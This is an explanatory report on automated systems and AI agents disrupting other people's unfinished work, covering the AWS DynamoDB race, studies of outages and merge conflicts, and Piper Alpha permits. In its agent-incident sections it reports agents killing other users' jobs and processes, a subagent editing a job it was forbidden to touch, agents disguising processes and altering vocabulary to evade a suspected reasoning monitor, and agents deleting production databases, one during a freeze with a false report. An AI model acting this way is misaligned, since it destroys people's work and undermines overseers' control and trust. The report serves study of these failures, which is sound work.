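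Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, added detail in a talk at AWS's re:Invent conference that December. Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Howard explains that the Enactors take turns using a lock on each endpoint. The lock is a text record in Route 53 that holds the owner's name and an expiry time. Every batch of changes begins by deleting this record and writing it again. If the record no longer matches what the Enactor expects, Route 53 rejects the whole batch. An Enactor that fails to get a lock waits and retries.

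That night, one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row. While it waited, the Planner produced more plans and the other Enactors applied them. The table shows the slow Enactor and one of the fast ones. Howard made up the plan numbers for his talk, but the events are in the order AWS reported.

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use at the regional endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up plan 110 and checks once that it is newer than the plan last applied. The check passes. | Applies plans as they appear. | The latest one applied |
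| Repeatedly fails to get a lock and waits. | Applies plan 145 to every endpoint. | 145 |
| Gets the lock on the regional endpoint and applies plan 110. | Starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 145. | 110 |
| | Deletes plan 110. | None |
| Can't apply any newer plan. | Can't apply any newer plan. | None |

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. By 12:38 a.m., engineers had traced it to DynamoDB's DNS entries. One alarm had pointed to the cause, but hundreds were firing, and the team needed 15 minutes to find it. The DNS records had long random identifiers, which tired people found hard to compare. Many of the repair tools required a working Enactor, so engineers repaired some of those tools first. They restored the DNS entries by hand at 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as the old DNS answers expired from caches.

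The Enactors could not repair the entry themselves because the previous plan had been deleted. Whenever an Enactor changed the plan in use, it also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that an operator could quickly go back to it. The Enactor's code could not set a pointer to a deleted plan, and because Route 53 accepted both changes or neither, it could not install a new plan either.

*DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!*, a programmer's critique of AWS's explanation, treats this as the real bug. Without it, an Enactor would soon have applied another plan, and the outage might have lasted only a moment. The bug also meant that accidentally deleting the record could have caused the same outage, even with no race between Enactors. The critique is right about the length of the outage, since the overwrite and the deletion explain why the entry became empty but not why it stayed empty for over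 two and a half hours. Still, the overwrite and the deletion matter, because a service this widely used should avoid even a short gap.

### Which check would have stopped it

The slow Enactor compared its plan with the previous one before it started work, and it still relied on that comparison long after newer plans had replaced the previous one. If it had repeated the comparison after getting the lock on the regional endpoint, it would have found plan 145 in use and could have discarded plan 110. No other Enactor could have changed the endpoint between that second check and the write, because Route 53 would have rejected the batch if the lock had passed to another Enactor.

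The lock alone gave no protection, because the slow Enactor held it. A fencing token that numbered the leases would not have helped, because the slow Enactor had just obtained its lease and would have had the highest number. The Enactor needed to compare plan numbers, as in a version check. Operators sometimes return to an older plan on purpose, so the check would also need to allow that.

A check during the clean-up could also have prevented the outage. As AWS describes it, the clean-up chose which plans to delete by age, on the assumption that plans that old were no longer in use. A rule against deleting the plan in use would have protected plan 110, but only if the program checked at the moment of deletion. Plan 145 was in use when the fast Enactor finished its updates, so an earlier check could have cleared plan 110 for deletion just before the slow Enactor applied it.

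Two programmers reproduced this race in simplified models. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used Spin, a program that tries every order in which the steps of concurrent processes can happen. With one Planner and two Enactors, Spin found an order in which one Enactor applies plan 4, the other applies plan 3, and the first then deletes plan 3 during clean-up. The error went away when Younas made the critical steps run without interruption. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a first version that treated an Enactor's whole job as one step and showed no race. The race appeared once the model had separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

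Both models are based on AWS's published description, not its code. They confirm that the described steps can produce the failure, but they can't show whether the real program had other faults. Making the whole job uninterruptible would cause long delays, because the other Enactors would have to wait while one worked through every endpoint. A second check for each endpoint would cause much less delay.

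After the outage, AWS built a formal model of its own and found that the original design did not have the race, which small changes over the years had introduced. On his blog Surfing Complexity (2025), Lorin Hochstein points out that a model made at design time would therefore not have caught it. AWS also used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the new model with the code running that night, and found differences that had led to the race.

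Until then, the clean-up's age limit had protected the system, but the time it allowed depended on how often the Planner wrote a plan. For example, if the clean-up always kept the latest 30 plans, an Enactor could safely fall 30 minutes behind with one new plan a minute, but only five minutes behind with one every ten seconds. Howard says most of the new plans were for added capacity or traffic shifts that could have waited, and that with fewer plans the race would never have surfaced.

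AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide within hours, before its engineers had identified the exact race condition. DynamoDB could run without them for a while because the existing DNS entries stayed as they were. The team had fixed and validated the code by 22 October and deployed it to every region by 28 October.

### How the outage spread to other automation

AWS still had trouble after the DNS repair because the outage had affected other automated systems. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses manager programs that hold a lease on each physical machine and renew it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases slowly ran out during the outage. Once DynamoDB was back, the managers tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure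 for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managers, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were in place.

AWS's load balancing service then removed working servers because their network setup was unfinished. New virtual servers were starting again, but a backlog delayed their network settings, and the service put some of them into use before the settings arrived. These servers failed their health checks although the servers themselves were fine, so the service removed them, then brought them back when they passed the next check. The constant switching overloaded the health check system, which began to take whole zones out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, which resolved the connection errors.

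AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed checks, much like the limit in Reddit's new autoscaler. Neither limit requires the program to detect an unfinished operation.

### What outage reports leave out

These reports are good evidence of how such a failure can happen. In the DynamoDB case, the engineers had logs from three systems and the code that had been running, and outsiders could rebuild the sequence from the published account. The details still took work to establish. Amazon Q first identified a failure at 6:49 UTC as the start of the trouble, but the outage had begun at 6:48, so that failure was an effect of the outage. Howard also conceded that "unusual delays" in AWS's report had been too vague, and explained that it meant one Enactor had failed several times in a row to get the lock.

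These reports can't be used to estimate how often automation disrupts unfinished work. Companies generally publish them after outages that customers noticed, so they include almost none of the overlaps that did no harm. Puppet ran on Reddit's autoscaler server 48 times a day, and some of those runs may well have reversed a manual change that nobody missed, but no report would mention it. Parse.ly writes that service restarts happen "all the time" in its data centers without trouble. The DynamoDB team had used its locking scheme for years, and Howard says its designers had expected a slightly older plan to replace a newer one occasionally, until the next update corrected it.

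In a more recent outage, on 12 November 2026, planned maintenance had reduced the capacity of the servers that connect users to Microsoft's email service. Traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting product, had also moved to those servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. According to Microsoft (2026), this combination was within normal limits and caused an outage only because of a hidden defect in Windows. The report explains what happened that day, but estimating the risk would also require knowing how many times these conditions had coincided without anyone noticing.

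## Incident reports in which AI agents disrupted other people's work

If an AI agent's action would not have done the same harm on a system it had to itself, somebody else's work was part of the cause. The best-known stories about agents on live systems involve deletion, such as an agent wiping a company's database. Many of them would have ended the same way if nobody else had been working on the system, so they are of little use for understanding unfinished work. The cases that fit best are less famous. AI companies describe some of them in documents about their own models, and the rest come from programmers who run several agents at once.

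### Other people's jobs and processes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several of them. In one, a user told the coding agent Claude Code to "cancel my job". The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic points out that this job could have belonged to someone else, but doesn't report whose it was or whether the deletion succeeded.

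The agent could probably have found out which job to cancel, because software that runs jobs on a shared cluster normally records who submitted each one. If the user had several jobs with similar names, the agent could have asked which one they meant. In a harder case from the same log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it listed the remote branches, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them. A branch is a separate line of changes to the code, and colleagues can also use the remote ones. Git, the program that tracks the changes, shows who last committed to a branch and when, but not whether that person still plans to finish the work.

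Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which other people certainly lost work in progress. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that no longer produced useful results. The model did this in a way that took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user. It had been specifically warned to be careful about this, so more information about the other users would probably not have helped much. Anthropic counts "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use of this model, nearly all with early versions. Not all of them disrupted other people's work, since the count includes leaks and attempts to get around access restrictions.

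Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a similar case, in which the agents also knew about the work in progress. A person had told a supervising agent and its subagent (an agent started to do part of the work) not to edit a running job. Both agents acknowledged the restriction in their own text, but the subagent then cited an instruction from the supervisor as approval to edit the job anyway.

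In another incident from the same system card, the agents knew much less. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 agents some math problems, and a flaw in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same directory. They shared files, utilities and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many agents killed other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. Some disguised the names of their processes, launched decoys or wrote background scripts to kill duplicates. Some assumed that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and killing processes based on what it found, so they changed their vocabulary.

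Those agents had many signs that something else was acting on the machine, but some of them were wrong about what it was. A list of running processes might not have helped them identify it, because if all the agents ran under one user account, every process would have shown the same owner. Someone would have had to tell them about the other agents or start each one in its own directory. Anthropic observed this behavior only once in its internal monitoring. It later gave three agents conflicting migration tasks in an experiment that *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as inspired by behavior in real-world deployment.

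Claude Code's auto mode partly addresses such mistakes by having a second model check risky commands before they run. The checker's default rules block changes to shared resources or to jobs that the agent did not create, so it doesn't have to determine whether anyone still needs a job. But it receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes tool output so that hostile text in it can't influence the checker's decisions, and this also removes any list of jobs and their owners. The checker let through 17% (about nine) of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly accepted something in the session as consent.

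### Several sessions in one checkout

A *checkout* is a folder with a working copy of a repository. It has one set of files, one current branch and one index, which holds the changes that will go into the next commit. Git commands work as if all of this belonged to whoever runs them. If several agents work in the same folder, one agent's command can pick up or overwrite what another has left there.

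*I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* describes a programmer who had two agents deleting files in a repository. The agents had staged 32 deletions (added them to Git's index) but had not finished the related work. The programmer then staged two files of his own and committed. Git commits everything in the index, so his commit included the agents' deletions. Nothing was lost, because he had already checked that the replacements contained the deleted material. If a replacement had been incomplete, the commit would have removed content that existed nowhere else in the current version.

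In this case a person disrupted the agents' work, which he could easily have seen. One command lists everything in the index, and a few minutes earlier he had told another agent to run it before committing. He skipped it himself because his own changes, to two documentation files, seemed harmless. They were, but the risk came from what the others had staged.

Coven's *Many Familiars, One Cauldron* describes two weeks in which up to nine agent sessions shared one checkout. One session tried to revise its own commit with Git's amend command, which replaces the latest commit. Another session had committed in the meantime, so the command replaced that session's commit instead. The first session had acted on a stale read, which it could have caught by comparing the latest commit's identifier with that of its own. Even then, a new commit could have arrived between the comparison and the amend.

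Another of Coven's incidents involved three sessions. One had carefully staged a set of changes. A second started to download new commits with an option that temporarily sets aside all uncommitted changes in the folder and then puts them back. Meanwhile, a third staged every change it found, committed them and pushed the commit to the server. This left the first session with an empty index and its work in an unrelated commit, but Git reported no error.

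*Fleet Interference* (2026), by a programmer who shares a repository with five agents, describes a case in which the same download option caused more damage. On 28 March 2026 he fetched the agents' latest commits while he had uncommitted scripts in his folder. Git set his changes aside and applied the commits, but it ran into conflicts when it tried to put his changes back, because the agents had changed the same files. Six data files were corrupted, and one that had listed 136 agents was empty. He now recommends committing the scripts to a separate branch first.

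Claude also overwrote another session's work at Anthropic. An engineer had asked it to translate a set of safety test prompts into six languages, and it force-pushed over a commit that a second Claude session, working on the same branch, had added. An ordinary push fails if the server has commits that the sender lacks, but a force push skips this check. Git also has a safer kind of force push that overwrites the branch only if it is still at the commit the sender last saw.

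Anthropic presents this session as one of four typical of its employees' experience, and picked it because its value score was near the median, not because of the collision. Four sessions are far too few to estimate a rate, but finding a collision in a session chosen as ordinary suggests that such events may be fairly common where people run parallel sessions.

### Work that another session was about to delete

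In Coven's most wasteful kind of failure, one session discarded another's work without any Git conflict. At 23:20, a session merged 286 added lines, including tests, to improve one screen of an application. A parallel session was already restructuring the program in a way that made this screen unnecessary. At 23:58 it removed the part of the program that still used the screen, and at 00:30, 70 minutes after the merge, it deleted the screen and its tests.

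Coven argues that no Git command or automatic test could have prevented this, because the plan to delete the screen existed only in the second session's context. That is true for the session that made the improvements, which had no way to find the plan. But by 00:30, the improvements had been in the shared code for over an hour, and the second session deleted the new tests along with the screen. It could have checked the recent history and asked whether the screen was still needed. The answer may well have been no, in which case the deletion was right and the effort had already been wasted.

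Duplicate work was rare in the same two weeks, although people often expect it from parallel agents. Most of the apparent duplicates that Coven found were single commits that had reached the main branch twice.

Coven and *Fleet Interference* both recommend giving each session its own worktree, a separate folder with its own branch and index. This prevents the accidents with shared indexes but not the deletion of the screen. A new worktree can also lack files a session needs, because it contains only committed files. In *Fleet Interference*, a program wrote a list of assignments and then created worktrees for four workers, but nobody had committed the list. One worker therefore found no assignments, did nothing and finished without an error.

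### Agents that meet a user's edits

In a coding project, the other actor is often the user, who edits a file while the agent is still working on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across such edits. This is stronger evidence than a single incident because it describes a tendency. It also fits the replica example, in which an agent mistakes someone's deliberate change for a fault and reverses it.

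OpenAI responded by changing the training so that a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions to Codex for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. Both measures apply only once the model has noticed the edit. If the model read a file ten minutes ago and now overwrites the whole file without rereading it, it can still erase a change the user made in between.

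### DataTalks.Club and Replit

Two of the well-known deletions by AI agents partly fit this description. In February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers data engineering courses. It used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a *state file*. Terraform's destroy command deletes every resource listed in that file. The founder, Grigorev, described the sequence of events in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

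1. Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the Terraform project that also ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep them separate, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month.
2. He was on a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of any resources and started to create all of them again. He stopped it partway.
3. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him a list first. The agent began deleting.
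4. Meanwhile, he copied the real state file from his old computer in an archive. He thought the cleanup was finished and pointed the agent to the archive.
5. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, which replaced the current state file with the one for production. Grigorev didn't notice.
6. The agent still had duplicates to delete and proposed using Terraform's destroy command for the rest. Grigorev found this reasonable and let it run.

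The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. AWS still had a hidden copy of the database and restored it 24 hours later.

The state file was older than the one it replaced, but it described production accurately, so the command could delete everything. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* calls the file outdated, but Grigorev's understanding of its contents was out of date. He agreed to the command on the assumption that it would delete only duplicates, which had been true before the file changed. The cleanup also overlapped with the transfer of the state file, but the agent itself had made the decisive change, so the incident wasn't caused by someone else's work that the agent couldn't see.

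The agent could also have checked first, because Terraform can list what a destroy command would delete, and the production database would have been on that list. By default, Terraform shows the list and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an automatic approval, which skips the confirmation. Rootly quotes him taking the blame for telling the agent about the archive before making sure the cleanup was done.

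In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database during a change freeze. The user had declared the freeze in an instruction to the agent, so the agent had received the one record that mattered, but the platform did not enforce the freeze. The case fits in part because the freeze was a person's statement that the system should stay as it was. However, it doesn't involve someone else's half-finished operation, and the deletion would have been just as harmful if the user had been away for the week. Fortune (2025) quotes the user as saying that he should have challenged the agent's report that it had deleted the database, because the report was wrong.

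### Famous cases without a collision

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running a Claude model, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes founder Jer Crane, who relayed the agent's explanation that it had acted on its own to "fix" a credential mismatch. The explanation he relayed does not mention anyone else's work.

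Accounts differ on the role of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, in an AWS interruption in December 2025. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro make changes, that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it calls user error, and says the event affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. Neither account mentions another person's unfinished work, so the case doesn't belong in this section.

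### Gaps in the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people and companies involved. Anthropic monitors most of its internal traffic, and the system card reports attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. That figure doesn't measure how often agents disrupt other people's work, and a monitor that reads one agent's transcript would probably miss many of those cases. For example, if an agent restarts a replica that an engineer is rebuilding, the agent's transcript shows only an alarm, a sensible diagnosis and a successful restart.

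An agent's own explanation cannot replace a log. The PocketOS agent explained its actions after someone asked it to account for them. Such explanations can be wrong about other actors, as when the Mythos 5 agents mistakenly blamed a keyword filter for killing their processes.

News coverage favors spectacular deletions. GeekWire reports that the Kiro story spent seven hours at the top of the news aggregator Techmeme, while a commit that includes 32 of someone else's deletions doesn't make the news. The coverage also contains errors. Mallett's article says Anthropic operates Cursor, but a different company makes it. After the Financial Times linked several outages of Amazon's online store to AI-written code, Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Amazon has an interest in giving that answer, and outsiders can't check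 it.

The incident database entry on DataTalks.Club is based on two reports, Grigorev's own post and a news article about the same incident. A count of entries like this is mostly a count of the mistakes people chose to publish.

The most serious gap in the reports is that they rarely include what the other actors were doing. Coven could reconstruct the timeline of the deleted screen to the minute because Git stores the time of every commit. In the "cancel my job" case, Anthropic has not published who owned the job the agent picked or whether that job was still doing useful work.

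## How often changes collide: outage studies and logs of agent runs

Single incidents can't show how common collisions are, but several research groups have classified large numbers of failures. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) studied 597 unplanned outages of 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015. They ran a web search for every service and every month, read the first 30 results, and collected 1,247 news stories and company reports on the outages. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage and gave it one or more of 13 cause labels, or "unknown".

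Upgrades were the most common known cause, with 54 outages. The paper gives this as 16%, which is a share of all 340 cause labels. Upgrades played a part in about 22% of the 242 outages with a known cause.

None of the 13 labels is for one change interfering with another. An outage can have several labels, but they often describe a single piece of work. For example, a 2014 outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service involved an upgrade, a configuration change, a human mistake and a software bug, all in the same rollout. Collisions may be recorded under other labels. In one case the paper discusses under human error, an operator put repaired storage nodes back into a cluster without switching on their protection, which led to an accidental reformat. The reformatting was probably automatic, in which case it collided with a repair the operator had not finished.

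*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's slides on the study (2023), the sample was 152 incidents, all with a complete post-mortem. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) repeats the breakdown by cause: code bugs 27.0%, dependencies on other services 16.4%, infrastructure 15.8%, deployment 13.2%, configuration bugs 12.5%, databases or networks 10.5%, and authentication 4.6%. These add up to 100%, so each incident counts under one cause. If a deployment collided with someone's repair, the incident would count as a deployment problem or an infrastructure problem, and the breakdown would not show that both were involved.

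Microsoft reports that engineers mitigated nearly 80% of the incidents caused by code or configuration bugs without fixing the code or configuration. Presumably they often rolled back to an older version or moved traffic elsewhere, leaving the system in a makeshift state until someone wrote the actual fix. An agent that starts work in the meantime could easily mistake that state for a fault.

### Failures during maintenance at Google

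Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016) come closer to counting collisions in *Evolve or Die*. They analyzed all 103 post-mortems that Google wrote about network failures over two years. In nearly 70 cases, a management operation such as a router upgrade was in progress on the element that failed.

The operation wasn't always the cause of the failure, and how strongly the number links failures to operations depends on how often these elements have an operation in progress anyway. Failures were about 40 times as frequent during operations as at other times if operations are in progress 5% of the time, but only about twice as frequent if they are in progress 50% of the time.

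The paper sorts causes into 19 categories, including "competing drains/upgrades". Draining a device means moving traffic away from it before working on it. Each category covers between 2 and 13 failures, so competing operations contributed to between 2% and 13% of the 103 failures. This range is the closest figure in these outage studies to a share of failures caused by collisions.

That figure is probably too low, because the other categories contain similar cases. During one upgrade, engineers were moving a bundle of links from one border router to another, and the link configuration and the routing information temporarily described different layouts. The mismatch triggered a bug, and a program that manages bandwidth wrongly marked the wide-area network as failed. It shifted the traffic of several metropolitan areas to Google's other wide-area network, which became overloaded. The program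 treated a half-finished migration as a failure, much as the agent did in the replica example, but the paper classifies the case as a cascade between control components.

A later paper from Google, *CAPA* by Liu, Scott and colleagues (2024), attributes at least 58% of outages in the company's data center networks since 2018 to management operations. This is a stronger claim than Govindan and colleagues' because it concerns cause, but the figure includes operations that went wrong with nobody else involved.

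Liu and colleagues also report that each of these networks has, on average, a hardware repair every 35 minutes, a controller software upgrade every two weeks and a switch software upgrade every four weeks. If a repair takes two hours, three or four are under way in each network at any moment, so almost any change overlaps with somebody else's work. Each network has about 15,000 repairs a year, so the great majority of these overlaps can't be causing outages, and counting overlaps alone would greatly overstate the problem.

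### What MAST counts

For agents, the nearest equivalent to an outage study is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six expert annotators derived its 14 failure types from traces (records of complete runs) of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 41.77% of the failures in these traces were specification issues, 36.94% were misalignment between agents, and 21.30% involved checking the result.

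Yang and colleagues attribute the whole middle figure to concurrency, but much of that category could also occur if the agents took strict turns. An agent can drift from its task or restart the conversation while every other agent waits. Concurrency may explain some ignored input, because a message can arrive while the agent is already writing its answer, but agents also ignore messages they received long before answering.

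MAST also covers a different situation from the one an operations agent faces. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST's traces come from systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, the program that coordinates their work. An operations agent's orchestrator does not coordinate an engineer rebuilding a replica. The paper lists failures of agents that keep private state and work for different people, and some of these have no counterpart in MAST.

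The percentages are shares of the failures that annotators found, so they would stay the same if the agents failed ten times as often. Even a perfect breakdown of the category would therefore not give a collision rate.

### Merge conflicts between coding agents

Public code repositories offer better data because Git preserves both sides of many conflicts. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge one branch into the shared code. If the branch and the shared code have changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict and someone has to resolve it.

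In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) started with 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents and kept the 142,652 that nobody had merged. They could replay the merge for 107,026 of these, and 27.67% of those had a conflict. The rate was about 10% for the smallest changes (a median of two lines) and over 30% for medium-sized ones.

The conflict rate of more than a quarter doesn't apply to all agents' pull requests, because the sample leaves out merged ones. Git doesn't keep the conflicts that people resolved before merging. The conflicts that Ogenrwot and Businge found put the rate for the original collection at a minimum of about 3%. For requests that were still open, they also tested against the current version of the shared code. A request left alone for months tends to develop conflicts as that code changes, so in some cases the request was neglected before it had a conflict.

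Conflicts rarely seem to be the stated reason for giving up on an agent's work. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues that attributes just over 1.1% of rejections to conflicts. In one example, a contributor abandoned a pull request to OpenAI's Codex repository after failing to resolve the conflict.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examines how often two agents' unfinished changes conflict with each other. The data cover 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, the two agents were separate sessions of the same product. A request that nobody closed counts as open until the end of the data, which inflates the overlap.

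They then picked one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two branches. Of the 716 pairs that they could test, the results were:

| Pair | Pairs tested | Pairs with a conflict | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

Taking only one pair per repository was a good decision, because ten repositories account for 91.4% of all overlapping pairs.

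In about 27% of the conflicts, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted. Coven's deleted screen was effectively a conflict of this kind, but Git reported no conflict because the edit was already in the shared code before the deletion.

The 19.8% figure doesn't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that agents lack "even the most basic level of horizontal awareness". A study of 2,731 Java projects, which Ogenrwot and Businge cite, found that people had to step in for nearly 20% of merges of human-written code. The two figures measure different things, but they give no reason to think that agents are much worse. Some pairs may also be rival attempts at the same task, in which case nobody would want to merge both.

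In other respects, 19.8% is too low an estimate of how often changes collide. It is the rate for a single pair of pull requests, and a pull request can overlap with many others. If it overlaps with five others and has an independent 20% chance of conflicting with each, the chance of at least one conflict is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. The replay also detects only textual conflicts. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name in a different file, Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program breaks.

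### Why there is no collision rate for live systems

None of these studies measures how often an operations agent's action on a live system disrupts an operation in progress, which is the rate that matters most for these agents. The merge conflict rates come closest, but they count cases in which Git detected the conflict and stopped the merge, whereas a server doesn't check a restart command against anyone's unfinished work.

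One reason collisions are hard to count is that the two operations involved usually have separate logs. When an agent's restart interrupts an engineer's rebuild, the failed copy job appears only in the engineer's log. Someone has to suspect a connection before comparing the two logs. If nobody does, the engineer starts the copy again and there is no incident for researchers to classify.

Post-mortems are also a poor basis for estimating how often failures happen, because companies write them to prevent the next failure. Google doesn't write a new one when a known failure happens again. Govindan and colleagues therefore warn against dividing the number of failures in their study by the number of scheduled operations, which also leaves out some automated operations.

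Near misses are even harder to count. Liu and colleagues built software that holds back risky changes to Google's networks, and they wanted to count the outages it prevented. They write that a complete list is impossible because nobody can define precisely what belongs on it. A blocked change might have caused an outage or had no noticeable effect.

### Records that would produce the number

It would be easier to count overlaps first and judge the harm afterwards. A company would need four kinds of records:

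1. Every agent command that changes something, with its time, its target and the time of the readings that the agent relied on.
2. Every operation of several steps, whoever runs it, with its owner, its targets, and when it began and ended.
3. A map of which parts of the system depend on which, because an agent can disrupt an operation without touching the same object.
4. For each overlap, the operation owner's answer to whether the command disrupted the work.

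A program can match the first two with the help of the third. The rate is then

$$\frac{\text{disruptive commands}}{\text{all commands}} = \frac{\text{overlapping commands}}{\text{all commands}} \times \frac{\text{disruptive commands}}{\text{overlapping commands}}.$$

If 5% of an agent's commands overlap with someone's operation and one in 50 of those does harm, the agent causes one disruption per 1,000 commands. The two factors are worth keeping separate because the overlap rate depends largely on how busy the system is, and so will differ a lot between companies, while the share of overlaps that do harm better reflects whether the agent recognizes unfinished work and leaves it alone.

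The second record will have gaps because engineers don't register everything they do, so the company should also take a random sample of the commands for which the program found no overlap and ask the people responsible for those targets whether they had an operation in progress at the time. It should count commands that a lock or a version check rejected separately, since an agent that often issues conflicting commands could otherwise appear careful only because those checks stopped them.

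Such a study would have to be large. If one command in 10,000 causes a disruption, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent commands is $0.9999^n$, which falls to 5% only at about 30,000 commands. A trial of a few hundred restarts with no collision is therefore very little evidence that an agent can issue thousands without one.

Management changes to Google's data center networks already pass through a single layer of software, which would be a natural place to keep the first two records. In their test environment, Tian and colleagues log every intervention by an agent and compute the share that was forbidden or went beyond the services affected by the fault. This measure correctly uses the agent's actions as the denominator, but no other operator has work in progress in that environment, so it can't capture how often an agent disrupts such work.

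## How organisations announce and protect work in progress

A machine that starts during a repair can kill the person working on it. Factories and oil platforms therefore have formal rules for announcing and protecting unfinished work. Some checks that engineers later built into software closely resemble these rules.

### Work permits and Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The platform used *permits to work*, documents that state which job workers will do, when, and which parts of the plant are safe. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), a permit is supposed to ensure that a job does not conflict with other work in progress.

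Most of the physical evidence sank, so the public inquiry under Lord Cullen relied heavily on witnesses. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, and an article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) describe the sequence of events that the inquiry considered most likely:

1. Two pumps, A and B, injected condensate (a liquid, mainly propane, that separates from the gas) into the oil export line. One was a standby for the other. Workers had isolated pump A for an overhaul but had not started it.
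2. Under a separate permit, a fitter removed pump A's pressure relief valve for recertification and covered the opening with a metal plate.
3. When the valve was ready, no lifting equipment was available to put it back. The fitter suspended his permit until the next day and left the plate in place.
4. About three and a half hours later, at 21:45, pump B stopped and would not restart. The operators knew about the overhaul and knew that it had not begun, so they restored power to pump A and started it.
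5. Condensate leaked past the plate, which nobody had fully tightened or tested for leaks, and caught fire. The first explosion came at about 22:00.

The permit for the valve existed, but the operators were unlikely to see it. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office rather than the control room and filed them by trade, so nobody could look up all the work on pump A in one place. The two permits did not refer to each other. The valve's normal position was one floor above the pump and about 15 meters away, so the operators could not see that it was missing.

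The platform's written procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect a job together before signing it off. Both groups were busy at shift handover, so maintenance workers had got used to signing permits and leaving them on a desk. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a chemical engineering safety center's summary of the inquiry's report, adds that the outgoing shift mentioned the pump but not the valve, and that neither the control room log nor the maintenance log recorded the valve work.

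The operators knew of one job on pump A, and it fully explained why the pump was off, so they had little reason to look for another. An agent could make the same mistake by finding a closed ticket that explains why a database is stopped, then restarting the database without looking for a second ticket.

The permit system had written rules, but it was, in Cullen's words, "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner". The year before, a rigger had died in an accident in which the night shift lacked information from the day shift. The company investigated and made some changes, but they had no lasting effect. Management concluded that the system worked because the lead safety operator, who monitored the permits, reported no problems. Yet the rigger's accident had exposed weaknesses in the system, and a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about it at a meeting at corporate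 headquarters earlier in 1988.

The guidance *Why are permit to work systems important?* from HSE, the British safety regulator, now recommends displaying permits together so that staff can check which equipment is under maintenance, and linking permits for related jobs. It also recommends leaving unfinished jobs safe, with clear instructions for the next shift. Thirty years after the disaster, the Loss Prevention Bulletin article judged that most permit systems worked as designed but that many had shortcomings. A common one was missing hand-back signatures, which record that a job has ended and the equipment has been returned.

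### Lockout and tagout

A permit protects workers only if others read it. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019) contains the US rules for lockout, which doesn't depend on reading. Before a repair, the worker shuts the machine down, cuts off its energy at a breaker or valve, and puts a lock there so that nobody can start the machine while the lock is on. The worker then releases any stored energy and checks that none remains.

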